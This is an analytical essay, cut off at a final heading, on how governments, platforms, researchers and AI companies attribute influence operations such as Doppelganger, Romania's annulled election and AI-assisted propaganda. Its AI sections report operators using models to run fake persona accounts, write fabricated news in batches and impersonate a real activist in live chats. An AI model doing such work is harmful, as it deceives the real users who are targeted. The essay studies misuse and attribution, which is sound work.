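GoLaxy could have run propaganda campaigns and developed AI personas without having used the personas in those campaigns. For example, DeepSeek released its open reasoning model in January 2025, a year after Taiwan's last presidential election, so personas built on that model can't have been used during that election. Personas built on an older model might have been, but showing that would require separate evidence, such as a list of accounts that matched real posts from the time.

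GoLaxy told *The New York Times* that it had not built a bot network or worked on elections in Hong Kong or elsewhere. Militarnyi's *Researchers Uncover Chinese Company Using AI for Propaganda* reported that the company also altered its website after the newspaper's inquiries. A company with something to hide would do both, but so might one that had exaggerated its products to win government customers and was embarrassed by the attention.

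For Doppelganger, by contrast, the FBI had records of actual use. OpenAI's records showed that people linked to the campaign had bought accounts for ChatGPT and similar tools and used them to write and edit articles and comments for rrn.media, one of the campaign's sites. SDA's leaked papers alone would have been less clear. One instruction reads, "Write a 400-character comment from a 38-year-old American woman". Laine and Morozova present it as guidance for human commenters, but it would work equally well as a chatbot prompt.

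## What governments, platforms and researchers can each show

The FBI could connect a Social Design Agency (SDA) employee to one of Doppelganger's invented media brands because American courts can order companies to hand over records. Meta can look up such records on its own platforms without a court order. Independent researchers usually can't do either and rely on public information. Each investigator's access limits what they can prove and how much of it outsiders can check.

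| Investigator | What it can see | What it publishes | Standard it states | What it may gain | How outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Intercepts, informants, court-ordered records | Short statements, sometimes court filings | ICD 203 for intelligence assessments | Diplomatic advantage | Rarely, except through court filings |
| VIGINUM | Public posts and website records | Technical reports with domains and dates | Four criteria, plus confidence levels | Support for French policy, a larger budget | Can repeat much of the technical work |
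| EEAS | Public material, partners' findings | Annual totals, maps of networks, some case reports | FIMI Exposure Matrix | A stronger case for sanctions and funding | Can check named cases, but not the totals |
| Meta | Accounts, logins and advertising payments on its platforms | Summaries of takedowns, lists of domains | Deception for removal, high confidence for naming | Credit for enforcing its rules | Can check domains, but not who ran the accounts |
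| Google | The same for YouTube and its other services | A sentence or two per network | No confidence scale in its bulletins | As for Meta | Hardly at all |
| Microsoft | Attacks on its customers, its own services, public posts | Narrative reports | High, moderate or low confidence | Sales of security products | Can check public examples only |
| Academic and non-profit labs | Public posts, leaks, data that platforms share | Methods, examples, sometimes full data | Varies, sometimes with peer review | Grants and press attention | Can repeat the work if the data survive |

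### Access and incentives

VIGINUM is a government agency, but much of its work resembles a research lab's. VIGINUM's *Défis et opportunités de l’intelligence artificielle* describes its task as analysing content that anyone can access on online platforms, although a decree also lets it process personal data automatically. It calls something foreign digital interference if four criteria apply, which VIGINUM lists in a public summary:

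- It could harm France's fundamental interests.
- The content is plainly inaccurate or misleading.
- Someone spreads it, or means to, artificially or automatically, on a massive scale and deliberately.
- A foreign state or a foreign non-state entity is directly or indirectly involved.

A foreign company acting for itself could meet the last criterion, so VIGINUM isn't always accusing a government when it reports "foreign digital interference". In March 2026 it detected a network that it named Rokh Solis and judged that it met the criteria. The network's websites and accounts attacked La France Insoumise, a left-wing opposition party, and several of its candidates in that month's municipal elections. This is modest evidence that VIGINUM looks beyond operations that hurt the government, even though its parent body answers to the prime minister.

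A similar test for American platforms is whether they will expose an American operation. In 2022 Twitter and Meta removed accounts that promoted US interests abroad and gave data on them to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The Twitter data alone included 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts, but the platforms did not share the technical details of their investigations. Meta gave the country of origin as the United States, and Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as "presumptive" origins. Neither platform named an organisation at that point.

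In November 2022, Meta linked a network of accounts on its platforms to "individuals associated with the US military" (Meta, 2022). Its willingness to embarrass its own government counts against the suspicion that American platforms only find foreign culprits. But the researchers who studied the accounts' posts could not test who ran them. Meta's wording also leaves open whether those individuals were carrying out government policy.

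Google tells outsiders less than that, as its regular bulletins list the YouTube channels it has closed and usually name a country or company it links them to, but give little or no evidence for the link. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* reports that Google, Facebook and Twitter announced more than 350 takedowns between 2018 and 2022. Counts of Russian or Chinese operations based on such announcements mostly reflect what the three companies chose to report.

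*Influence Operations Researchers Want Guidance on Best Practice* (Jackson, 2022) describes a workshop of about thirty leading investigators from research groups, platforms and governments. The independent researchers said they had some room to publish speculative attributions if they labelled them clearly. Company and government staff faced greater legal and political risks, so they usually named a culprit only when highly confident. If a small lab publishes a tentative finding and Meta publishes a firm one, the difference may therefore reflect the risks each faces if it is wrong, as well as the evidence each has.

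Some participants also worried that the need to attract funders and journalists encourages inflated claims. Outside reviewers could catch some of these claims, and 57 percent of respondents to a related survey said they used such reviewers. Government employees were the least likely to have their work reviewed, even by colleagues, perhaps because of secrecy.

### The FIMI Exposure Matrix

The EEAS presented its FIMI Exposure Matrix in March 2025 as a way to connect individual channels to a state. It sorts them into four categories, and EEAS applied these to roughly 3,000 of the channels that recurred most often in incidents during 2025:

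| Category | Share of channels | Connection to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Official state channels | 2.5% | Open |
| State-controlled outlets | 7% | Open |
| State-linked channels | 4.5% | Hidden, but attributed |
| State-aligned channels | 86% | Not attributed |

The matrix makes it harder to confuse an embassy's account with an anonymous Telegram channel that says the same things. Its weakness is the last category, which holds about 2,600 of the 3,000 channels. The EEAS describes these channels as covert assets, which suggests they are hiding a connection to a state, but it also says it hasn't attributed them. Some probably are hiding one, but others may belong to people who simply agree with Moscow or Beijing and prefer to stay anonymous.

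Attribution of the incidents is similarly incomplete. The EEAS attributed 29 percent of 540 incidents to Russia and 6 percent to China, and left 65 percent unattributed. It says the unattributed ones show signs of coordination with known Russian or Chinese networks. Such signs are better evidence of a link than shared opinions, though a sympathiser's reposts could look similar. In the foreword, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, writes that "we know who our enemies are", a much more confident claim than the figures support.

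A single label per channel also can't express different levels of certainty about the operator and the sponsor. VIGINUM (2024) said it had demonstrated that the company TigerWeb helped create and run the sites in the Portal Kombat network, but it treated links between the network and other Russian influence organisations as a hypothesis. Someone using the matrix would have to decide whether a site run by a known company for an unknown client is "state-linked" or only "state-aligned".

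### Scoring the attributions themselves

DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital research laboratory, tried to rate attributions instead of channels. DFRLab's *Making sense of foreign interference claims* (2020) introduced a public database of claims about interference in that year's US election. Each claim earned one point for every statement that applied to it, out of 18:

- **Credibility (5 points):** the source has no direct financial interest in the outcome, has diverse and transparent funding, doesn't strongly endorse an ideology, has no link to a political campaign, and has not previously promoted false information.
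- **Objectivity (3 points):** the wording is neutral, the headline is accurate, and the text separates fact from argument.
- **Evidence (5 points):** the attribution illustrates the methods used, puts the operation's impact in context, names those allegedly responsible, explains their goal, and uses information that only this source could obtain.
- **Transparency (5 points):** it gives access to data or archived links, explains its method, can be repeated from open sources, admits its limitations, and has outside corroboration.

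DFRLab treated anything that scored 15 points or more as especially reliable and advised careful scrutiny of anything that scored six or fewer. An intelligence agency that published no data, method or caveats could still earn 13 points from the other three parts, which is below the top grade but far above the warning level. The scheme also gives a point for naming a culprit, whether or not the name is right, so a cautious report that names no one scores a point lower.

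The score therefore measures how well someone has presented an attribution, so a wrong attribution could score highly. It is still useful as a checklist, particularly for journalists. Two of the claims with the greatest media impact in 2020 were among the least transparent. In one, unnamed officials alleged that "foreign adversaries" had infiltrated the George Floyd protests.

Technology companies generally supplied the most evidence, and US agencies supplied little that the public could see. US officials made 14 of the 37 claims against Russia but 10 of the 19 against China. The Trump administration may have preferred to talk about China, or the agencies may have had secret evidence that others lacked, but the database can't distinguish these explanations. DFRLab's *Evaluating contradictory foreign interference allegations in the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) found agencies, companies and media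 outlets explaining the same event in conflicting ways, so the database sometimes records several answers to one question.

### Doppelganger, one finding at a time

Several investigators developed the Doppelganger attribution over two years, building on each other's work. The German news site T-Online exposed part of the campaign in August 2022. Alaphilippe, Machado and colleagues (2022) followed this up with the Swedish foundation Qurium in *Doppelganger*, a report for the Brussels group EU DisinfoLab. They found more than 50 domains imitating 17 media organisations. One fake *Bild* page ran a reader poll with results that were written into the page's code before anyone voted and added up to 95 percent.

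Alaphilippe and colleagues used only open sources, including Meta's advertising library and CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking public posts. The same actor operated the cloned domains and had bought some of them through a Russian registrar. Computers with Russian settings had produced the videos, and one of those computers was in the GMT+8 time zone, which covers Irkutsk but also Beijing and Perth. Alaphilippe and colleagues concluded that the evidence pointed to actors based in Russia, but they named nobody and did not entirely rule out a false flag. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger* published the list of domains, so others could check the technical work.

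Meta announced its own takedown on the same day, 27 September. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*, Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) traced the operation to Russia and reported more than 60 websites. Their investigation had also begun with German journalism, so the two findings shared a starting point. DFRLab gave Meta further information. In December, Meta also named two Moscow companies, Structura National Technologies and SDA.

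This was the biggest advance in the case until 2024. It was probably independent of the earlier technical work, because Meta had account and payment records that EU DisinfoLab couldn't see. But Meta did not publish the evidence connecting the companies to the accounts, so readers had to trust Meta. It also had an interest in the matter, because it had sold the operation about $105,000 of advertising by September 2022. *Influence by Design* (CheckFirst, 2025) examined how SDA kept using Meta's advertising system. Naming the buyers didn't help Meta hide its ad sales to the operation, and it's hard to see what the company would have gained from naming the wrong ones.

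Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spoofs French media and government websites* reports that in June 2023 VIGINUM identified more than 350 fake domains, including a copy of the French Foreign Ministry's site, and linked them to the campaign Meta had found. The additional domains were new evidence of the campaign's size. EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022) says that VIGINUM also confirmed Meta's attribution to the companies. VIGINUM knew Meta's conclusion when it started, so its agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than if it had identified the companies independently.

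France's foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, added that Russian government entities had taken part in spreading the material, according to EUvsDisinfo. Taking part could mean only sharing it, which would not show that the state was behind the campaign. Meta had already noticed Russian embassies' pages sharing the campaign's content on a few occasions, and an embassy can share an article it approves of without having commissioned it.

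The EU sanctioned both companies and SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, in July 2023. The legal text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1563* (2023), says that someone "has been identified" as a key actor, but not who identified them or how. Its entries for the two companies use nearly the same wording. They list the same Moscow address, which helps connect the companies to each other but not to the fake websites. The sanctions froze assets and banned travel, which no earlier finding could do, but they added almost no public evidence.

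They weren't clearly independent either. The Record's *EU sanctions individuals, organizations connected to Russian disinformation network* says the campaign caught the EU's attention after France exposed it. The article also describes all seven people and five organisations on the list as part of the same operation, but the regulation itself lists only Gambashidze and the two companies as participants. The other entries concern different projects, some linked to Russian military intelligence.

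US agencies then extended the accusation to the Kremlin. The State Department blamed the same companies for an operation in Latin America in November 2023, and the Treasury imposed sanctions in March 2024, saying that they had acted at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. In its announcement, the Treasury didn't show how it knew this. The evidence came that September in the FBI's affidavit for seizing the campaign's domains. SDA's papers and the FBI's email and device records were independent of Meta's account records and Qurium's domain list.

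German officials also had data that researchers lacked. Bavaria's domestic intelligence service obtained it from two of the campaign's servers, which recorded 828,842 clicks from May 2023 to July 2024. EU DisinfoLab says Bavaria's reports also added evidence pointing to Russia.

By then at least five governments or government bodies had blamed the two companies or their managers, but they relied on some of the same evidence, so these are not five separate confirmations. Meta's records, SDA's papers and the FBI's email records are much closer to being independent, and they all point to SDA. The firm's role is therefore about as certain as anything in this field, although no court has tried SDA or its staff.

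The Doppelganger campaign continued even after its culprit was known with certainty. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (July 2024) traced its links through European companies a year after the EU's sanctions. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) found twelve replacement sites that appeared within a day of the US seizures, with the same names but new endings such as .cc and .pw.

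It is also less certain which campaigns belong to Doppelganger than who runs it. Journalists and officials have used the name for other Russian campaigns, including Matriochka, which targets fact-checkers and journalists. EU DisinfoLab says no verifiable evidence suggests that all these efforts are centrally coordinated.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania annulled its 2024 presidential election before most of the evidence about a suspected influence operation had emerged. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round on 24 November with about 23 percent of the vote. On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified several short papers from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The Constitutional Court annulled the election two days later, after Romanians abroad had started voting in the second round.

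According to the papers, about 25,000 TikTok accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote, including 797 that dated from 2016 and had done little until then. The papers also reported that a user called "bogpr" had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu, and that influencers had received money for videos that described the qualities of a good president without naming a candidate. They compared this to a campaign that Russia had run in Ukraine and described Russia's general hostility towards Romania, but did not show a payment from Russia.

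Within weeks, the best evidence about the influencers pointed instead to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The Romanian investigative site Snoop reported on 20 December that the tax authority had traced the money for that campaign to the party. The party had hired a communications agency, which used an online marketplace for influencers. The party denied paying anyone to promote Georgescu, and the agency said that someone had changed the slogan in its instructions.

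If Snoop was right, the comparison with Ukraine misled the authorities, since many advertisers pay influencers to follow a script. Georgescu's supporters, or a Russian operation, may still have hijacked a campaign that the Liberals paid for. Comments under the videos often promoted Georgescu, but they don't show who organised them.

The Liberals' money doesn't explain the payments from the "bogpr" account either. The account belonged to Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian cryptocurrency businessman. Prosecutors detained him in March 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters, and he denied wrongdoing. His case identifies a source of the payments in Romania, but it doesn't establish whether anyone else had supplied the money.

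TikTok's findings are hard to reconcile with the papers. In December 2024 the company said it had removed about 27,000 accounts that a seller of fake engagement had used to promote Georgescu and a far-right party. Such sellers work for anyone, so the removals did not identify the customer. In documents that Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published in February 2026, TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign. TikTok had better data than the Romanian services, but it also had a reason to play down the problem, since the Commission was investigating whether the company had failed to protect the election. The Republicans who published the documents wanted to show that European regulators were censoring speech.

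In September 2025, Romanian prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order after the annulment. They also said, more broadly, that Russia had waged a long online campaign to influence Romanians. That may well be true, and EEAS lists Romania among the countries whose elections Russia targeted in 2025, when the vote was rerun. But a Russian campaign could have existed alongside Romanian payments, and evidence of the campaign doesn't show who was behind the payments.

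The Constitutional Court's grounds for the annulment included undeclared campaign money and unequal treatment of candidates on social media, which could be unlawful whether or not Russia was behind them. Critics can accept that someone broke the rules and still object that the court cancelled an election on evidence nobody had been able to test. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul elections solely on the basis of classified intelligence.

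The Romanian case had a far more drastic consequence than Doppelganger and much weaker public evidence about the sponsor. The EU imposed sanctions seven months after Meta named SDA, and could have lifted them if Meta had been wrong. Romania's judges had two days before the runoff. A rerun could give voters another choice but couldn't restore the original contest, and Georgescu was barred from standing in the rerun.

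### Who can still attribute

The 2024 edition of DFRLab's database lists more than 40 attributions, almost half of them US government announcements or actions (DFRLab, 2024). Several of the US offices that did this work have since closed. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had blamed SDA for the Latin American operation, lost its legal authority in December 2024, and the department closed the center's successor in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. In August 2025, the director of national intelligence announced plans to dismantle most of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated warnings before the 2024 election.

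American intelligence agencies can still intercept communications, so the government may see nearly as much as before, but it now has fewer people whose job is to look for influence operations and tell the public about them. A drop in American announcements would therefore be poor evidence that Russia or China had become less active.

Researchers have also lost access to platform data. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, so EU DisinfoLab could not repeat part of its Doppelganger investigation today with the same tools. DFRLab had to drop its measure of how widely each attribution spread because it relied on CrowdTangle and data from other platforms. Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company and cut much of its safety staff.

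The EEAS recorded 88 percent of the items in its 2025 incidents on X. It attributes this partly to easier access to data, because most other large platforms reveal even less. Since the figure partly reflects where the EEAS could look, it doesn't show that X hosts nearly all foreign manipulation.

Platforms still publish some reports. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) described networks based in Benin, Ghana and China, and included new technical details about Doppelganger. AI companies now publish attributions too, based on their own users' records. But the kind of cooperation that exposed the pro-American accounts in 2022 would be much harder to arrange now. It depended on data from Twitter and Meta, and on researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which Stanford largely wound down in 2024.

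European institutions have taken over some of the work. EEAS (2026), which covers the service's activities in 2025, describes a new internal hub that turns its own and others' findings into early warnings. The EEAS also published a joint technical report with VIGINUM and the British foreign ministry on African Initiative, a Russian news agency. The EEAS and VIGINUM have agreed to group activity into "information manipulation sets", meaning recurring behaviour, tools and resources that analysts presume come from the same actor, even if they don't know who it is. This lets them track a campaign without naming a sponsor too early. The agreement also means that when the two bodies reach the same conclusion in future, readers will need to ask whether each did its own analysis.

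EU law may restore some of the access researchers have lost. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from large platforms under the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law covers research on risks to the EU, so it won't give a Kenyan university the same right to investigate an operation aimed at Kenyans.

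Newer projects share some of these limits. The Authoritarian Interference Tracker, which ISD (2026) launched in July, covers Russia, China and Iran. Those are sensible priorities for a group that studies threats to democracies, but the tracker would not include an operation like the one Meta linked to the US military.

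## What counts as AI involvement, and what AI companies can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes two users of its AI model, Claude. A Kenyan marketer often gave Claude batches of 50 political tweets or topics and asked it to make them sound more human. A user in Bangladesh wrote a program called "fake_news_3.py" that had Claude invent 15 headlines and three full stories at a time, while a second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. The label "AI-enabled operation" fits both cases, so readers can't tell from it whether a model edited someone's sentences or produced most of the content.

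### Describing AI use by task

AI involvement means any use of an AI system in an operation. A useful description says which task the AI did, how much of that work it did, and whether a person checked the result. OpenAI and Anthropic have published examples of at least six tasks:

| Task | Example | What the example doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Translating and polishing | Iranian operators had ChatGPT refine long English articles | That AI wrote the articles |
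| Drafting | A user linked to a Russian network got seven tweets from one prompt | That AI posted them |
| Making images | Chinese operators ordered cartoons of Donald Trump | That AI chose the theme |
| Writing code | Chinese operators asked for code to log in to social media accounts | That AI decided what the accounts did |
| Reporting to managers | A Chinese user had ChatGPT edit status reports | That AI played any part in the operation itself |
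| Deciding what accounts do | Claude chose whether fake accounts would like, share, comment on or ignore a post | That AI chose the political aims |

In the last example, from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), a commercial service ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries and gave each account a persona with its own politics. Claude helped keep the personas consistent, decided how they should react to other people's posts, and wrote their replies and the prompts for image generators. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users. Anthropic thought the narratives resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but had not confirmed that a state was involved.

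One operation can also use AI in very different ways. Anthropic's September report describes a network linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Its members told a shared AI agent to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, and then to use the activist's name in live political conversations with that person's contacts. But the network also had a committee that approved content, so both "automated" and "AI-assisted" would be misleading labels for the whole operation.

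An operation can be labeled "AI-enabled" even if its operators used AI mainly for internal work. OpenAI's October report is called *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, but in the Russian half of it the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI mostly did not see them use its models to create campaign content. Earlier operations also mixed human and AI work. Michigan Public (2024) reported that none of the operations in OpenAI's first report of this kind, in May 2024, relied only on AI-generated content.

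### What the company's records contain

A company that runs an AI model can see its users' prompts, the model's outputs and the account records. This evidence is unusual because people tell a chatbot things they would never post. The Iranian users in one of Anthropic's cases repeatedly named their institutions and jobs. An account's other work can also be revealing. The "Stop News" accounts, which OpenAI (2025) thought belonged to a marketing company, also made advertisements for unlicensed online gambling.

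Location is harder to establish. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, so operators there use VPNs, and investigators have to rely partly on the language of the prompts, which can mislead them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Most of the users involved wrote prompts in Russian, but OpenAI traced the activity to Armenia, Uruguay, Pakistan, Argentina and Kazakhstan. Someone could also write prompts in Russian to frame Russia. Operators had little reason to do this in 2023, but OpenAI has now been publishing reports based on users' prompts for more than two years, so careful operators know that its staff may read them.

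The most distinctive evidence an AI company can have is a match between its model's output and a public post. The February report also covers ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with a large Telegram following. One of them generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of the seven on six different X accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. Two people might independently write a phrase as short as "Shame on NATO", but six longer texts from one batch won't appear on six accounts by chance.

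Such a match shows that the accounts' posts had a common source, but not that one person controlled them. OpenAI could not confirm how the texts reached the accounts. The Rybar user might have run all six accounts or supplied text to several customers.

A match between a post and text in a ChatGPT conversation is evidence of who wrote the post only if the conversation came first, because users can also paste in existing posts to translate or summarise them. In the Rudnev case, a Russian-speaking user edited an article with ChatGPT on 26 October 2025 and it appeared online the next day, so the user was not pasting in an article that had already been published. Exact matching also fails if operators rewrite the output. Some now remove the em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. In one article on a Ghanaian news site, removing them left the text garbled but still recognisable.

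### The Chinese law-enforcement user

In one case in the February report, OpenAI linked a ChatGPT account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help planning a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan had six parts, including negative comments, complaints from fake foreign residents, and anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The status report covered five of the plan's six parts.

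It also named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", a rare phrase that OpenAI found on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, together with memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right links and American tariffs. A YouTube channel using it dated from 27 October. The user could have copied the hashtag from someone else's campaign and claimed the credit. The refused plan is better evidence that the user was connected to the campaign, because it described the campaign's themes about two weeks before the posts appeared.

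The link to law enforcement depends more on the user's own words. Much of the material consisted of reports on "cyber special operations" against dissidents, which named hundreds of staff and more than 100 tactics. One report described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That name is the logo of revealscum.com, which OpenAI had linked to the Spamouflage network in 2024. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023. The match supports the link, but OpenAI's 2024 finding was public, so an outsider could also have known about the site.

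Outsiders can test some of the user's other claims. The reports said that operators had made fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents, and OpenAI found five accounts imitating the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. No one can check most of the claims about offline activity from public sources. For example, the user wrote that operators had forged documents from an American county court to get a social media account removed.

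The operation used ChatGPT mainly for editing. None of the public posts against Takaichi that OpenAI found seemed to come from its models, although one Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. The user also claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models that anyone can download, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The operation may therefore have used a great deal of AI, almost none of which OpenAI could observe.

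### Data centres and tariffs

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts that likely originated in China. OpenAI called the first the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign. Its operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. OpenAI judged that they were likely a social media team at a private technology company, which it did not name, working for provincial governments.

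OpenAI's published evidence includes prompts in Simplified Chinese, the use of VPNs, and work reports that the users uploaded or asked ChatGPT to edit. One of these work reports explained how to build believable Facebook personas and keep backup accounts. These documents are good evidence that the users ran accounts professionally. Readers have to trust OpenAI about the employer and its clients, because it didn't publish the passages that identified them.

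AI did more of the work here than in the Takaichi case. ChatGPT wrote comments, drew comic strips, added text to pictures of the electricity market, and extracted usernames from lists. The users also asked for code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions there. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li".

The second group ran "Tech and Tariffs", the campaign with the "water army" and the Trump cartoons. OpenAI could not identify the institution behind it. The users had ChatGPT write comments, edit work reports and draw the cartoons, which they said must not show Xi Jinping. They also asked for a system to monitor public opinion and collect posts by "key persons". ChatGPT gave them about 500 words on storing and managing data, but nothing on gathering it.

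OpenAI had an obvious interest in both stories. It needs data centres, and readers who learn that Chinese accounts oppose them might dismiss Americans who do too. In its report, OpenAI calls the data centres a foundation of American technological leadership and warns of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", which is advocacy more than attribution. But it also acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing worries, and it found no sign that they had shifted public opinion. OpenAI would have had little reason to include that if it wanted to blame China for the opposition.

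The conflict is sharper in "Tech and Tariffs" because the linked X accounts spread the false story about stolen ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to post text from OpenAI's models, so the company couldn't use its records to connect them to the ChatGPT users. The connection came from comparing public posts. Outsiders could in principle repeat that comparison, although X has apparently suspended the accounts that quoted the same post. OpenAI is much better placed than outsiders to know that the theft claims were false, but those claims would also have damaged OpenAI.

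### The Burke Institute's denial

In the International Burke Institute case from August, OpenAI found that one of the ChatGPT users promoting the institute also wrote German posts for "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), a Telegram channel critical of Ukraine and the German government. Another user made logos for that channel and for others aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. A reader of the institute's website could not have seen this link between its promotion and the wider set of channels.

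The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it said that third parties' use of its name or publications did not alone show cooperation, coordination or funding. That is true, and it reasonably answers the evidence that apparently ordinary users shared its articles. It doesn't explain why the institute's own Substack account posted replies that ChatGPT users in Russia had written, though the institute could say so if someone else ran that account.

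Journalists checked other parts of the story. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University whom the site listed as an expert, told *Fortune* she had no association with it. Another listed author learned of her inclusion only when the magazine called. Two others, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute existed. Archived copies of the site showed nothing published before October 2025, although OpenAI's sample of articles began in September. Someone may have backdated the earliest articles, or the archive may have missed them.

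After OpenAI's report, the site also changed the author of the migration article from Kate Howell, the food scientist, to Kate Hooper, who had co-written the original. OpenAI thought the false attributions were meant to hide where the articles came from, but the similar names suggest that this one was a careless mix-up. All these checks support the finding that the site misused real people's names and work, but they don't show whether its promoters were in Russia. That claim still depends mostly on OpenAI's account records.

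### "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines"

OpenAI named the Russian operation behind the fake research centre in Latin America "Dark Clark", after "Mia Clark", the persona who ran the centre. The operators used the Mia Clark persona to pay the centre's researchers and direct their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026). OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them the researchers' own work. Apart from the forgeries, the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, but also to translate and edit material.

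Much of what OpenAI learned came from those reports. In one, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in Peru in May 2026 from a fake address of Lima's education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles revile. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. Huo (2026) noted in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports gave details of campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

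But the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, as OpenAI warned. A match with a newspaper story shows that the event was reported, and anyone who had read the paper could have claimed credit for it. A draft of the email written before the events would be much stronger evidence. So would the photographs that some schools supposedly sent back, if nobody had published them.

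The possible connection to Politology has the same weakness. Lautman reports that the operators claimed credit for work already linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. Either a member of Politology or a competitor who wanted to copy it might do these things, and OpenAI left the question open.

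"Bogus Bylines" was the Iranian operation with seven invented journalists, which OpenAI thought was probably for hire. The operators wrote their prompts mainly in Persian and connected through VPNs. They used ChatGPT to refine long articles, draft emails to editors, prepare internal reports, and write batches of comments in English and Persian. Antoniuk reported that OpenAI didn't name the dozen or so outlets that carried the articles, but NPR identified two of them, the community section of the American site Daily Kos and the British site Middle East Monitor. Anyone can therefore find some of the articles and see that their supposed authors have no traceable careers, but the articles alone won't show how much of the wording came from ChatGPT.

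### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's September report covers nine influence operations, and in several of them AI did far more than it did in "Dark Clark":

| Target | Attributed to | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A local coordinator for Politology | Wrote radio scripts and staff contracts, advised which employees to fire |
| Readers on six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Wrote or rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites |
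| Malaysian voters | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish company | Helped build software to run about 1,000 fake X accounts |
| Audiences of Russian state media | Four users who worked for or supplied the outlets | Turned news and official statements into articles and captions |
| Iranians and foreign audiences | People at three Iranian propaganda institutions | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and personas |
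| Rural Bangladeshis | One man or woman in Gaibandha District | Invented news in fixed batches |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to the MEK | Impersonated an activist in live chats |
| Kenyans | One marketer | Wrote and refined tweets |
| Critics of the United Arab Emirates | UAE government officials | Wrote UN testimony and profiles of politicians |

Anthropic's attributions vary in how far they go. It found no evidence that a government directed LKM's network, and didn't know which customers had paid for the network's articles on the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It also found no proof that Bangladesh's Awami League had paid for or directed the fake news that favoured the party. But it had "high confidence" in the link to the UAE, and mentioned a file of instructions that named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. A contractor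 hoping for business could write that too, so the claim needs more support than the file.

The Central African case has the best outside support. In July 2026 the investigative group INPACT published subscription invoices for ChatGPT and Claude that it tied to Artur Tevosyan, a Politology coordinator in the country, according to Lautman. A tip from INPACT also led Anthropic to the account, and Anthropic says INPACT's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. Because of that tip, the two findings weren't independent from the start, but they rest on different kinds of evidence, invoices and chat records. Anthropic also called the operation "Russian state-directed". That description depends largely on the separate claim that Russia's foreign intelligence service controls Politology, for which the public evidence is weaker.

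The state media case is the easiest for outsiders to examine. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that exactly matched Claude's output, and Sputnik's state ownership is publicly known. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' work had passed through Claude, so one matching post does not justify calling Sputnik's output as a whole AI-generated.

### What one company cannot see

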